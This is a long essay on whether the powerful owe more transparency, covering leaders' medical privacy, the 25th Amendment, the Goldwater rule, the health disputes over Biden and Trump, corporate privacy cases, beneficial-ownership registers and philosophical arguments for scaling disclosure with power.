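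In *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the temporary ban but held that the lasting one violated freedom of expression. The court thought the first judge had good reason to act so soon after the death, when the family was grieving. Nine months later, the grief mattered less, people could read the text on the internet, and the family had won damages. The court agreed that the public had an interest in knowing about a head of state's serious illness and in debating whether someone who knew he was gravely ill should hold the office.

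Under French law, a doctor's duty of confidentiality continues after the patient dies, and even the patient can't release the doctor from it. The right to sue for invasion of privacy, however, ends at death. Mitterrand's family could sue over his medical secrets because Gubler had passed them to the publisher while Mitterrand was alive. The European Court of Human Rights left these rules in place. It held that the passing of time weakens the case for banning a book, but not the doctor's duty of confidentiality.

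So a publisher may eventually be free to sell a book that its author broke the law to write. Because the judges relied on copies already sold, their ruling also favours publishers who distribute quickly. The judges didn't have to decide what would happen if a doctor exposed a president who was still in office, when voters would need the information most.

### Removing a president without a diagnosis

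The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution, ratified in 1967, deals with presidents who can't do the job. Under section 3, a president can hand power to the vice president and take it back by writing to the leaders of Congress. Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush did so for medical procedures (Office of Rep. Greg Stanton, 2026).

Section 4 of the 25th Amendment covers presidents who can't or won't step aside. The vice president takes over at once by signing, together with most of the Cabinet, a written declaration that the president can't do the job. The president can reclaim power by declaring that no inability exists. If the vice president and the Cabinet repeat their declaration within four days, Congress normally has 21 days to decide, and the president returns unless two thirds of each chamber votes that he is unable to serve. Nobody has ever used section 4.

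None of these steps requires a doctor, an examination or a diagnosis. The test is whether the president is unable to do the job, so it would cover a president in a coma or one held by kidnappers. A vice president could take over without telling the public what was wrong, and a president with advanced cancer who still works well could stay in office.

This design protects medical privacy, but it works only if the people who make the declaration know the president's condition. Wilson's Cabinet went months without meeting him. Cabinet members also owe their jobs to the president, so they have reason to wait too long before making the declaration.

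Other democracies are often no better prepared. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues (2025) write in *Mental incapacity in high office* that the rules on mental incapacity in many of them are poorly defined, untested or missing. Prime ministers are easier to replace than presidents because their party or parliament can usually remove them without giving a medical reason.

### Diagnosing politicians from a distance

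Mental illness has caused the sharpest disputes, partly because outsiders think they can see it. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he wasn't, 657 said he was, and the rest said they didn't know enough to answer. The magazine announced on its cover that 1,189 psychiatrists thought him unfit, and its articles suggested that he was paranoid.

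Goldwater lost the election and sued. In 1968 a jury found that the magazine had published with actual malice and awarded him $1 in compensatory damages and $75,000 in punitive damages. Higher courts let the verdict stand.

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted a rule, now called the Goldwater rule, that bars psychiatrists from giving a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. Critics object that the rule silences the people best able to recognise a dangerous illness and leaves the subject to amateurs. But four fifths of the psychiatrists *Fact* wrote to didn't reply, and those who did disagreed about Goldwater, so the survey gives little support to diagnosis at a distance.

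The rule and patient confidentiality together leave voters with very little expert information. A psychiatrist who has examined the president needs the president's consent to speak, and one who hasn't shouldn't offer a diagnosis.

*Mental Illness in U.S. Presidents Between 1776 and 1974* (2006), by Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz, used biographies to assess the mental health of 37 presidents. Psychiatrists compared passages from the biographies with standard diagnostic criteria and judged that 18 of the presidents (49%) had probably had a psychiatric disorder at some point, most often depression. In ten cases the disorder was evident in office, and they thought it had probably impaired the president's work in most of those.

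The method has serious limits. Biographers of some presidents had letters and doctors' notes, while others had much less, and biographers in general may have favored dramatic episodes. The reviewers also relied on passages chosen by one colleague. A national survey published in 2005 found that about 46% of American adults meet the criteria for a disorder at some time in their lives, so presidents may not differ much from other Americans. If the estimates are roughly right, a rule excluding everyone with a psychiatric history could have disqualified half the presidents, including Abraham Lincoln.

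### Biden and Trump

In February 2024 Joe Biden's physician, Kevin O'Connor, declared the 81-year-old president fit for duty. O'Connor reported a neurological examination but no cognitive test. On 27 June Biden struggled to finish his sentences in a televised debate, and he withdrew from the election less than four weeks later.

Later reports claimed that Biden's aides had hidden signs of his decline. Republicans in the House opened an inquiry and called his doctor, Kevin O'Connor, who refused to answer their questions in July 2025, citing medical confidentiality and his right against self-incrimination. Their report that October accused the aides of a cover-up. Democrats replied that the witnesses had said Biden carried out his duties, and Biden has denied that he declined mentally in office. He refused to take a cognitive test while president, so no published result can help settle the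 matter.

Trump has published more test results, but they haven't ended the argument either. After an examination on 26 May 2026, his physician, Sean Barbabella, reported normal neurological findings and a score of 30 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test, and concluded that Trump was "fully fit" to serve. IBTimes UK's *Trump Dementia Claims* (2026) points out that a perfect score can't rule out every neurological condition.

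In April, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, asked Barbabella to test Trump's cognition more thoroughly and publish the results, citing Trump's threats against Iran on social media. The White House called the Democrats' campaign political and accused them of hypocrisy over Biden. In November the psychologist John Gartner said that Trump's outbursts could be a sign of frontotemporal dementia. The Goldwater rule doesn't bind Gartner because he isn't a psychiatrist. But his claim rests on public behaviour, and no doctor has publicly confirmed it.

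Sceptics have better grounds for questioning how the White House releases information. In October 2025 Trump told reporters that he had had an MRI scan, but in January 2026 his physician said it was a CT scan and had shown no abnormalities, according to Newsmax's *Trump* (2026). A 2015 letter said Trump would be the "healthiest individual ever elected to the presidency", but the doctor who signed it later told CNN that Trump had dictated it, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Round-the-Clock Medical Bubble Revealed*. These episodes don't show that the 2026 report is wrong, but it has the same weakness as Biden's report because it comes from a doctor who works for the patient.

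### Who should examine a leader?

Members of both parties have proposed more testing. In January 2026 Trump said candidates for president and vice president should have to pass a cognitive test. In July a proposal by the Democrat Marie Gluesenkamp Perez for cognitive testing of members of Congress failed on a voice vote, according to *Dem's cognitive decline crackdown wins rare conservative praise* (Schmad, 2026).

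Section 4 allows Congress to create a body to take the Cabinet's place, a power Congress has never used. In April 2026, Raskin introduced a bill that would create a 17-member commission for this purpose. The leaders of both parties would choose the members, who would include physicians, psychiatrists and former senior officials. The commission could examine the president, but it could declare the president unable to serve only if the vice president agreed.

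| Proposal | Who would learn the result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication of medical records | Everyone | Leaders may avoid doctors |
| Compulsory cognitive tests for candidates | Voters, if someone published the scores | A screening test can miss illness, and a pass mark probably needs a constitutional amendment |
| Raskin's commission | The commission, then the public if it acted | The vice president must agree, and party leaders choose the members |
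| Regular examinations by independent doctors, with a confidential report to a small body | That body | It could leak the report or bury it |

Raskin's bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Very Strange Behaviour'* (2026), so a new version would have a better chance of passing. But Trump could veto it, and JD Vance would have to support any declaration.

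Aviation offers some evidence for the worry that leaders will avoid treatment. American airline pilots over 40 need a medical certificate every six months, and the regulator sees their results but passengers don't. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 pilots by William Hoffman and colleagues, 56% said they had avoided or withheld something in their medical care for fear of losing the certificate. Pilots chose whether to answer, so the true share may be lower. Even so, confidentiality alone didn't reassure these pilots, because they could still lose their jobs by reporting a health problem.

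Politicians face the same incentive. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Shares Doctors' Warning* (2026), Trump told a rally in October 2026 that a doctor had warned him about taking a cognitive test: "If you do poorly, it's going to be a big story". No doctor has confirmed the conversation, but a poor result would have been a big story. Secrecy can also harm patients. Mitterrand's doctors sent his samples to a laboratory under a false name, and after his death relatives and a cancer specialist disputed whether he had received proper treatment.

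Stigma makes it riskier for leaders to disclose illness. Sandro Galea, then dean of public health at Boston University, blamed the secrecy around presidents' health on voters who expect an impossible standard of health, Yahoo Finance reports. A president who takes medicine for depression may work better than one who refuses it, yet publishing their medical records could do more damage to the one who takes it.

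The hardest problem for any panel is preventing partisan use. Raskin's commission would divide appointments between the parties, which keeps one side from controlling it but invites a split along party lines. Giving every president the same examination each year would help, because nobody would have to make an accusation to get one. The doctors could publish only their conclusion about whether the president can concentrate, remember and make decisions, and keep the names of illnesses and medicines confidential.

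### Why health is harder than money

An official can sell shares that create a conflict of interest but can't get rid of Parkinson's disease, so disclosing it may lead to losing the job with no way to fix the problem. Financial reports also show conflicts fairly directly, since a holding in Nvidia matters to decisions about Nvidia. A diagnosis is a much weaker guide to whether somebody can govern, as the difference between Kennedy and Wilson shows.

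Medical information also depends on what the patient tells the doctor. A leader who expects publication may not mention a symptom, and the illness may get worse, whereas an official's shares stay the same whether or not a reviewer sees the form. Publishing a diagnosis can reveal relatives' health risks too, because some diseases run in families.

On the other hand, the stakes are higher, because an American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval. Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University who studied the privacy of chief executives, told Fortune that investors who dislike how an executive is running a company can sell their shares, but citizens can't leave so easily. The scaling principle therefore gives a strong reason to check whether a president can do the job, but a much weaker reason to publish the president's medical file, because voters can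 know that a president is capable without knowing which medications he or she takes.

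## Why do companies have less privacy than people?

Like a person, a company can own property, sign contracts and sue a newspaper. But American courts let investigators see a company's records in situations where a person could refuse. The courts have reasoned that the state may inspect companies because it creates them, and that a company has no feelings or private life to protect. Neither reason depends on how powerful the company is.

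### A creature of the state

In 1905 a federal grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, was investigating illegal restraints on trade in the tobacco business. It ordered Hale, the secretary and treasurer of the supplier MacAndrews & Forbes, to bring the company's agreements and correspondence with six other firms, and every letter the company had received from thirteen more. Hale refused to hand over any papers or answer questions about the business, partly because he might incriminate himself. Congress had already given witnesses in such cases immunity from prosecution, which left the question of whether he could refuse on the company's behalf.

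In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a corporate officer could not claim the privilege against self-incrimination on the corporation's behalf. The justices reasoned that an individual "owes nothing to the public" so long as he respects other people's rights, and that his rights are older than the state. But a corporation is "a creature of the State". It receives special privileges and is presumed to exist for the public's benefit, so the legislature may check whether it has abused those privileges. The justices also noted that illegal agreements between companies often leave no evidence except in the companies' papers, so many prosecutions would fail if officers could withhold them.

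The ruling left companies some protection, since the justices held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, covers them too. They thought the demand for nearly all of MacAndrews & Forbes's papers was far too broad. Hale still lost because he had refused to answer any questions.

The argument from state creation doesn't work for organisations that people can set up without the state's permission, such as trade unions. In *United States v. White* (1944), the Court ruled against a union official who had refused to give a grand jury his union's records. The justices stopped relying on the state's power to inspect what it has created and introduced the second reason, holding that the privilege against self-incrimination is a personal one that only "natural individuals" have.

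### The salt companies

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, had ordered Morton Salt and other producers to stop certain pricing practices, and a court had backed the order. The companies filed reports showing that they had complied. About four years later, in 1947, the Commission demanded much more detailed reports, including complete statements of prices and terms of sale. Morton Salt and one other producer refused, and the government sued them for $100 per day of delay.

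In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the companies called the Federal Trade Commission's demand for information a fishing expedition. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that it was one, but still ruled for the Commission. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals in the enjoyment of a right to privacy". An agency may check that a company is obeying the law even out of "official curiosity", provided that it has authority over the subject and its demand is reasonably definite and relevant.

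Jackson gave several reasons, including the privileges that companies get from government. Another, their "collective impact upon society", comes close to the scaling principle. Elsewhere in the opinion he suggested that Congress might have excused individuals from these reports because their businesses were relatively small or less able to resist. But he was explaining Congress's possible reasons, and he didn't make a company's duty to answer depend on its size.

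### The one-man company

From 1965 to 1980 Randy Braswell ran a business in Mississippi under his own name, dealing in equipment, land, timber, and oil and gas interests. In 1980 he turned it into a company, and a year later he set up a second company to own the first. He was the second company's only shareholder. State law required three directors, so he appointed his wife and his mother, who had no say in the business.

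In 1986 a grand jury ordered Braswell to produce the books of his two companies. He accepted that the contents weren't privileged, but he objected to handing them over, because doing so can itself be evidence that the records exist, that the person has them and that they are genuine. If he had still been trading under his own name, the courts would have had to let him try to prove that handing over the books would incriminate him.

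The Court ruled against Braswell, five to four, in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a person who keeps a company's records holds them as its agent, however small the company is. Producing them is therefore the company's act, and a company has no privilege against self-incrimination. Rehnquist also worried that a different rule would hamper prosecutions for white-collar crime. The ruling bars prosecutors from telling a jury that the defendant personally delivered the papers, though they may say that his company did. The majority left open whether the same rule applies when the defendant is the company's only officer and employee, because the jury would then inevitably conclude that he delivered them.

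Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, objected that the investigation was aimed at a person. He thought the privilege against self-incrimination protected "the realm of human thought and expression", and that Braswell shouldn't lose it just because a company he worked for never had it. Kennedy would have given Braswell a narrow immunity for the act of producing the records.

The two reasons don't support the majority's decision equally in this case. The first supports it because Braswell accepted inspection in exchange for the advantages of a company, such as protecting his personal property from its creditors. The second supports it much less, because Braswell himself might have gone to prison, and he had an inner life even if his companies didn't. Neither reason depends on power. Braswell had about as much power in 1986 as he'd had when he did business under his own name, and his company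 had to open its books on the same terms as a national salt producer.

### AT&T's embarrassment

In 2004 the telephone company AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission that it might have overcharged the government under a programme that helps connect schools and libraries. It paid $500,000 to settle without admitting liability. A trade association representing some of AT&T's competitors then asked for the investigation file under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records.

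The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy". AT&T argued that "personal" should cover corporations because federal law defines "person" to include them. All eight justices who took part in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an adjective's meaning can differ greatly from its noun's, as with "corny" and "corn". If a chief executive tells a colleague she has something personal to discuss, nobody expects to hear about company business. Roberts concluded that "personal privacy" suggests privacy "evocative of human concerns".

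Elizabeth Wydra of the Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group, went further, saying that Congress could not give corporations the "dignity interests" that the exemption protects. But the justices interpreted only one phrase in one statute and left open whether companies have any privacy under the Constitution. The Commission also withheld AT&T's cost and pricing data under a separate exemption for commercial information, and protected the privacy of employees named in the file.

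### What each reason can justify

The argument that companies are created by the state gives the government a positive reason to inspect their records, but does little to justify disclosure to anyone else. In *Hale* the justices required a company to open its books "at the suit of the State", which is closer to confidential filing than to publication. The argument is also weaker than it was in 1906, when the justices could say that an individual received nothing from the state beyond protection of his life and property. A doctor with a state licence and a farmer with a subsidy receive a good deal more, and few people think they should open their private papers in return.

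Companies have no inner life, so disclosure can't embarrass them. This removes an objection to publishing a company's records, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to want them. The argument also applies imperfectly, because those records contain employees' emails and customers' names, and disclosure can embarrass those people.

### Company premises in Europe

European judges have been more willing to say that companies have privacy. In 1985 French competition inspectors raided the offices of road-building firms simultaneously, without a judge's permission, and seized documents. In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated article 8 of the Convention, which protects the home as well as private life. A later dissent quotes the judgment as holding that "the time has come" to extend respect for the home, in certain circumstances,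 to a company's offices. The Court also awarded the companies money for non-financial harm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company can be harmed only in its business.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects companies less than people. In *Bernh Larsen Holding AS v. Norway* (2013), tax inspectors demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared, including employees' private emails. The judges accepted that article 8 applied but found no violation, because Norwegian law contained safeguards, such as sealing the copy until the review. They also gave the authorities more latitude because the order was addressed to companies. This narrows the difference between European and American law, since American companies can also object to unreasonable searches and European ones often lose.

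### The people behind the company

Because officials can hide behind companies, many governments keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. A common test is whether someone holds about a quarter of the shares or has effective control in some other way.

A 2018 EU directive required member states to let anyone see a company owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake. In 2021 *Le Monde* and other news organisations copied Luxembourg's register to trace who owned companies there, which they could hardly have done by asking for one file at a time.

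In November 2022, in *Luxembourg Business Registers*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the general public's access to registers of company owners, much as it had limited Lithuania's online declarations that August. The case combined two challenges from Luxembourg, one from a company called Sovim and the other concerning a businessman who said that he often travelled to unstable countries and that publication put him at risk of kidnapping. The judges accepted that fighting money laundering was important, but thought it mainly a job for public authorities and banks. The earlier rule had limited access to people with a legitimate interest, and the European Commission said that this phrase had proved hard to define. The judges held that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access.

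The judges also held that the EU's commitment to transparency concerns the work of public institutions, so it can't by itself justify publishing private people's details. On this view, a billionaire with stakes in 40 companies is a private person. The judges said that journalists and campaigners working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in seeing this information, but Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries closed their registers to the public within days, and reporters lost access too.

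A directive adopted in 2024 is meant to fix this. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to give access to people with a legitimate interest, and must presume that journalists, academics and civil society groups working on financial crime have one. Owners can ask who has looked at their entry, but they must not be told a journalist's identity. Otherwise, a corrupt owner could learn a reporter's name and know that a story was coming.

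### The American register

The United States went from having one of the most ambitious registers of company owners to having almost none. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed at the start of 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The filings were confidential, but law enforcement agencies could consult them, as could banks with the customer's consent.

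The Act exempted listed companies, banks, and any company with over $5 million in annual revenue, an office in the United States and more than 20 full-time employees there. So a corner shop had to report its owner and a large manufacturer didn't, which reverses the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows. Congress exempted large companies because a company with a factory and a payroll is a poor way to hide who owns it, and other agencies already know about it.

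Small businesses sued, and in March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress had no power to pass the Act, because states charter companies and merely forming one isn't interstate commerce. The *Hale* justices had faced a similar question, since MacAndrews & Forbes had a New Jersey charter. They said that the federal government could inspect such a company to enforce its own laws on commerce, but disclaimed any general federal power to supervise state corporations. A Texas judge blocked the Act nationwide in December 2024, and the Supreme Court lifted his order the next month.

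Two months later, in March 2025, the government dropped most of the reporting requirement it had been defending. FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, more than 99% of those the Act had covered, and no longer required foreign companies to report their American owners. In December 2025 a federal appeals court in Atlanta reversed the Alabama ruling and upheld the Act, but its decision didn't restore the requirements FinCEN had waived.

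| Rule | Companies that report | Who can see the owners |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive of 2018 | Companies formed in the EU | Anyone, until the 2022 ruling |
| EU directive of 2024 | The same, plus some foreign companies | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest |
| Corporate Transparency Act as first applied | Most small companies | Government agencies, and banks with consent |
| The same Act since March 2025 | Only foreign companies registered to do business in a state | The same |

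A minister's cousin who wants an anonymous company can now form one in many American states without telling the federal government who owns it.

### Duties that grow with size

Legislatures require more disclosure from some large companies. In the United States, a company whose shares trade on an exchange must publish audited accounts, its executives' pay and its main business risks. The same applies to an unlisted company with more than $10 million in assets if enough people own its shares, usually 2,000. These rules protect investors, so they depend more on how many shareholders a company has than on how it affects everyone else. Cargill, a family-owned grain trader with annual revenue above $150 billion, doesn't have to publish such reports, but a listed biotechnology firm with 30 staff does.

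Other thresholds measure influence more closely. British employers with 250 or more staff must publish the gap between men's and women's average pay. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish a searchable archive of their advertisements, assess the risks they create for society and give approved researchers access to some of their data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failures in its advertising archive and in giving researchers access to data. X had no listed shares at the time, so the American rules for public companies wouldn't have applied to it.

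## What could justify asking more transparency of the more powerful?

Under the laws described so far, a minister must accept more openness than a clerk, a film star more than her neighbour, and a small company more than a sole trader. People have offered at least six justifications for these differences. If a justification is sound, a legislature should also be able to use it to decide whom to cover, what they should reveal, who should see it and when the exposure should end. Those answers can then be compared with existing laws.

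### Accountability for borrowed power

Officials use power that citizens have lent them. Because the power is lent, citizens are entitled to check how officials use it, which they can't do without information. Officials therefore owe the public information about what they do in office and about private interests that could distort it.

The Harvard political philosopher Dennis Thompson reasoned this way when he wrote that officials "should not expect to enjoy the same protection as ordinary citizens do". He added that holding officials to account also protects other people's privacy, presumably because officials can read tax files and police records. In *The Political Privacy Dilemma* (2023), John William Devine treats the passage as typical of philosophers' views on the question.

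The argument also applies to unelected officials. Fordham IPLJ's *Do Political Candidates Have Privacy Rights* (2020) explains that citizens may consent directly, in an election, or indirectly, through people they chose to act for them. A contracting officer, for example, gets his authority indirectly.

On this argument, the rules should cover everyone who uses public power, but require them to disclose only facts that bear on how they use it. The information should go to whoever can act on it, which means voters for a minister and superiors for a contracting officer. French law comes close to this by publishing ministers' declarations and showing most civil servants' declarations only to inspectors.

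The argument only loosely supports the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows. A minister has more decisions to account for than a clerk, but the clerk owes just as full an account of the few she makes. The argument also gives no reason to expose anyone outside government, such as a film star or a billionaire.

### Accepting the role

People may give up some privacy in exchange for something they value. Anyone who runs for office knows it brings scrutiny, so a politician who objects later is complaining about a bargain they chose to make. *Privacy and the Public Official* (Allen, 1999) describes a version of this bargain in which officials accept scrutiny in return for prestige and pay. The justices in *Gertz* also gave more weight to a person's choice to enter public life than to their ability to reply to defamation.

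Anita Allen, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls a panel discussion with a young member of Congress from a prominent political family. He told the audience that his office obliged him to open his finances and family life to the public. Privately, he admitted that he deeply resented this and that his staff had warned him not to say so. Officials can accept a post without agreeing that its disclosure terms are fair.

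A bigger problem is that an official's choice to take office could justify any terms a legislature announced in advance, including publication of the official's diary. So the argument can't settle what officials should reveal, to whom or for how long.

The argument that people give up some privacy by choosing public life has little to do with power. It covers a contestant on a reality show but not Prince Albert, who inherited the throne of Monaco and still lost a privacy dispute with *Paris Match*. It also doesn't cover officials' families. For example, Ethics and Journalism's *Best Practices* discusses whether a news outlet should identify a politician's child as the star of a school musical, when the child chose to perform but did not choose to have a parent in politics.

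### Capacity to do harm

People may take precautions against those who could seriously harm them, and a greater danger justifies a more intrusive precaution. Some precautions require information about the dangerous person. Assange reasoned this way when he linked openness to the dangers that power creates.

On this view, the rules should cover airline pilots and technicians who handle dangerous viruses, as well as ministers. These people should disclose whatever helps to predict the harm they could do, such as a pilot's heart condition or the origin of a minister's money. The information should go to a body that can prevent the harm, since passengers can do nothing useful with a pilot's blood pressure readings. Checks should continue until the danger ends, which may be long after the person has left office.

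Banks' checks on politicians fit this pattern well because they are confidential, depend on risk and can continue after a minister resigns. Pilots' medical certificates fit it too. The rules on presidents' health don't, since American law doesn't require the president, who can order a nuclear strike, to have even a confidential medical examination.

This is one of the two arguments, out of the six, that scale most directly with power, provided that power means the capacity to cause harm. But it is a much better reason for inspection than for publication.

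### Correcting unequal power

In his 1997 book *The Transparent Society*, the science fiction writer David Brin argued that freedom is safest when all citizens know enough to hold one another accountable. Since the government will watch the public, he argued, the public should also watch the government.

In *Privacy and Power* (2008), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that equal disclosure doesn't help when the two sides have unequal power. A police officer who learns a driver's name can search databases, open a file or put the driver on a watch list. The driver can ask for the officer's name too, but gains no comparable power.

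Schneier compared existing power to an exponent applied to the value of new information. Suppose a driver's power is 1, a police officer's is 3, and each learns a fact worth 2. The driver gains 2¹, or 2, and the officer gains 2³, or 8, so the exchange widens the gap between them. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured power this way.

He argued that information gives people power over others, that the strong gain more from it, and that government works best when the gap between rulers and ruled is small. He concluded that forced openness is generally good when imposed on government and bad when imposed on ordinary people.

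He gave the example of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested in 2005 over a shooting. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and a detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges. The recording showed how the detective had treated a suspect but revealed nothing about the detective's savings or family.

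Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, asked who would decide which people count as a dangerous elite. He thought elites would write the definition and exploit its exceptions. Recent legislation partly supports this view. British members of parliament pressed for lighter bank checks on themselves, and Congress exempted large companies from its register of company owners.

Brin also compared an open society to a restaurant, where diners rarely eavesdrop because everyone can see them. Screens between the tables would only hide the eavesdroppers. The comparison works when the diners are roughly equal, but less well when one diner's employer is at the next table. Mayes, in *Privacy in a Transparent Society*, distinguishes openness in all directions, which he thinks could make people more tolerant, from the one-way kind that repressive governments need. Schneier's proposal is also one-way,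 but it makes the government visible to citizens rather than the reverse.

If the aim is to correct unequal power, the stronger party should reveal its conduct to the weaker one for as long as the imbalance lasts. That would apply to landlords and employers as well as ministers. This reasoning fits laws that give citizens access to government records, and partly fits the EU's rules for very large online platforms. Confidential filing is harder to justify this way, because a contracting officer's Form 450 gives information about him to his employer, the stronger party. It may still protect the companies that bid for his contracts.

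### Being able to answer back

The other reason in *Gertz* was that officials and public figures can usually reply to a false story. If the law should protect people most where they can't protect themselves, it can give prominent people less protection against libel.

This argument covers people only while they have an audience, as Justice Blackmun argued in Wolston's case. A reply can correct a falsehood, but it can't make readers forget a true story about an illness. The argument also can't justify requiring anyone to file a report. It depends more on fame than on power, because a popular singer can reach millions of people and a senior bank regulator may have no audience.

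### Being a creation of the state

The last argument comes from *Hale v. Henkel*, where the justices reasoned that the state may inspect companies because it creates them and gives them privileges. This argument applies to companies of every size for as long as they exist, and under it investigators may see their business records.

The argument may apply to public offices, because the law also creates ministries and the post of minister. It would then justify making the minister's official correspondence and list of meetings public, but not the minister's own savings, because the law didn't create the person who holds the post.

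### Comparing the arguments with the laws

| Reason | Who should be open | About what | To whom, and for how long | Closest existing rule | Does it grow with power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability for borrowed power | Everyone who uses public power | Their decisions, and interests that could distort them | Voters or superiors, while in office and later for past decisions | French declarations | Loosely |
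| Accepting the role | People who chose a public role | Whatever they knew they would have to reveal | Whatever the announced terms say | American limited-purpose public figures | No |
| Capacity to do harm | Anyone who could cause serious harm | Facts that help to predict it | A body that can prevent it, until the danger ends | Bank checks, pilots' medical certificates | Yes |
| Correcting unequal power | The stronger party | How it treats the weaker one | The weaker party, while the imbalance lasts | Public access to government records | Yes |
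| Being able to answer back | People with an audience | Nothing, but they lose some protection against false stories | No disclosure, and the loss ends when the audience goes | American libel law | No, it follows fame |
| Being a creation of the state | Companies and public offices | Their own records | Investigators, while the body exists | Orders for company books | No |

None of the six reasons explains all the laws. An American official's husband who works as a bank teller has no public power, sought no public role and has no audience, yet his employer's name goes on a public form. Only the capacity to do harm comes close to explaining this, because someone could bribe the official through him. But that risk would justify showing the form to an inspector, not publishing it. The laws also let Cargill keep its accounts private, despite its power over farmers and buyers.

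Almost every argument for asking more transparency of the more powerful applies to an elected president. A president holds power delegated by voters, sought the job, could start a war, has more power than any private citizen and can reply to any newspaper. This may be why the scaling principle seems obvious to people who have presidents in mind. The arguments lead to different conclusions about a princess, a policeman or a family company.

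### The public's own interest in politicians' privacy

Most of these arguments treat privacy as something politicians want but that harms the public. Devine, a philosopher at Swansea University, calls this the orthodox view, on which a politician's claim to privacy weakens with each promotion. British voters seem to agree at least partly. In a 2006 survey he cites, only 26% thought members of parliament and ministers should have a right to keep their private lives private, though only 24% thought the media should examine every aspect of those lives.

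Devine argues that the public also benefits when politicians have privacy. Rules can't tell a leader whether to go to war or what schools should teach, so citizens depend on the leader's judgement. He thinks exposure damages that judgement in several ways:

- It discourages capable people from standing, especially women, because society still judges their family and sexual lives more harshly than men's.
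- It teaches ambitious young people to avoid mistakes and unpopular opinions, so they reach office with little experience to draw on.
- It weakens the friendships and marriages that keep leaders in touch with ordinary life.
- It makes leaders afraid to try out an unusual idea, or to admit an error to a colleague or a diary.

Since judgement matters most at the top, Devine concludes that people who enter politics have a reason to be given more privacy. This is the opposite of the principle that privacy shrinks as power grows. He accepts that other reasons may outweigh this one, and he doesn't resolve the conflict between politicians' privacy and voters' need for information.

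Devine also says that his argument concerns incentives and doesn't depend on whether politicians act on them. This is hard to accept, because he defends privacy on the grounds that it benefits the public, and an incentive that nobody follows does the public no harm. The evidence from India and Russia supports him a little, but it can't show that the incumbents who left had better judgement than their replacements.

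His standard examples of private information are health, sex, family and religion, so the argument has less force against asset declarations. Publicity may harm a politician's marriage, but letting an inspector know which shares the couple own is unlikely to harm it much. A private diary can also record abuses of power. Allen recounts that Senator Robert Packwood, who resigned in 1995 after women accused him of unwanted sexual advances, had described financial and sexual misconduct in his diary. A firm right to keep such a diary secret would also have protected him.

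### Nagel and Mendus on private character

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended concealment more broadly. In his essay *Concealment and Exposure*, quoted at length by the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that reticence protects people from needless conflict and protects "the inner life from a public exposure that would cause it to wither". He thinks people who have to reveal everything start to deny, even to themselves, whatever doesn't suit their public image.

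Nagel applied this to Clarence Thomas. In 1991, Anita Hill accused Thomas, then a Supreme Court nominee, of sexually harassing her when she worked for him. Thomas denied it, and the Senate narrowly confirmed him. Nagel thought the conduct Hill described, even if it had happened, was crude and offensive but "completely irrelevant to the occupation of a position of public trust".

In *Up Close and Personal* (2010), the philosopher Sue Mendus disagreed, pointing out that people had long used the privacy of sexual and family matters to protect men who mistreated women. She also quoted Amy Gutmann and Thompson, who argued that some private conduct is too closely connected to an official's job to stay private. One of their examples was an attorney general who belonged to a club that discriminated against black people and women.

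Mendus thought character mattered too. She drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who imagined an honest candidate who can win only by making a corrupt deal with a local party boss. Walzer thought voters might want him to make it, but only because he is the kind of person who would feel guilty about it. Voters who think this way need to know something about the candidate's conscience.

Her conclusion resembles the scaling principle. The more power a post gives someone, and the more it relies on their discretion, the more the public may expect to know about their moral character. Supreme Court justices are an extreme case because they can serve for life and a bad appointment is hard to correct.

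Mendus then drew back because she worried that decent people would refuse to submit to such an examination and leave "the second rate and the shameless". She also thought that scandals used up public attention. She believed that anger over MPs' expense claims for duck houses and moats had crowded out debate about Afghanistan in the 2010 British election.

Her criticism of Nagel is convincing in the Thomas case, but it doesn't need a general claim about character. Hill described how a manager treated a subordinate, partly at the agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. If Hill's account was true, the conduct was an abuse of official power. Investigators could have examined it without asking about Thomas's marriage or conscience.

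### What voters may ask

According to Devine's summary, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that each voter in a democracy decides what matters in a candidate. The majority can't tell a voter that adultery is irrelevant any more than it can tell her which party to support. A right to vote would therefore include a right to the information she thinks she needs. Schauer allowed exceptions for criteria that are morally wrong to use, such as sexual orientation or disability.

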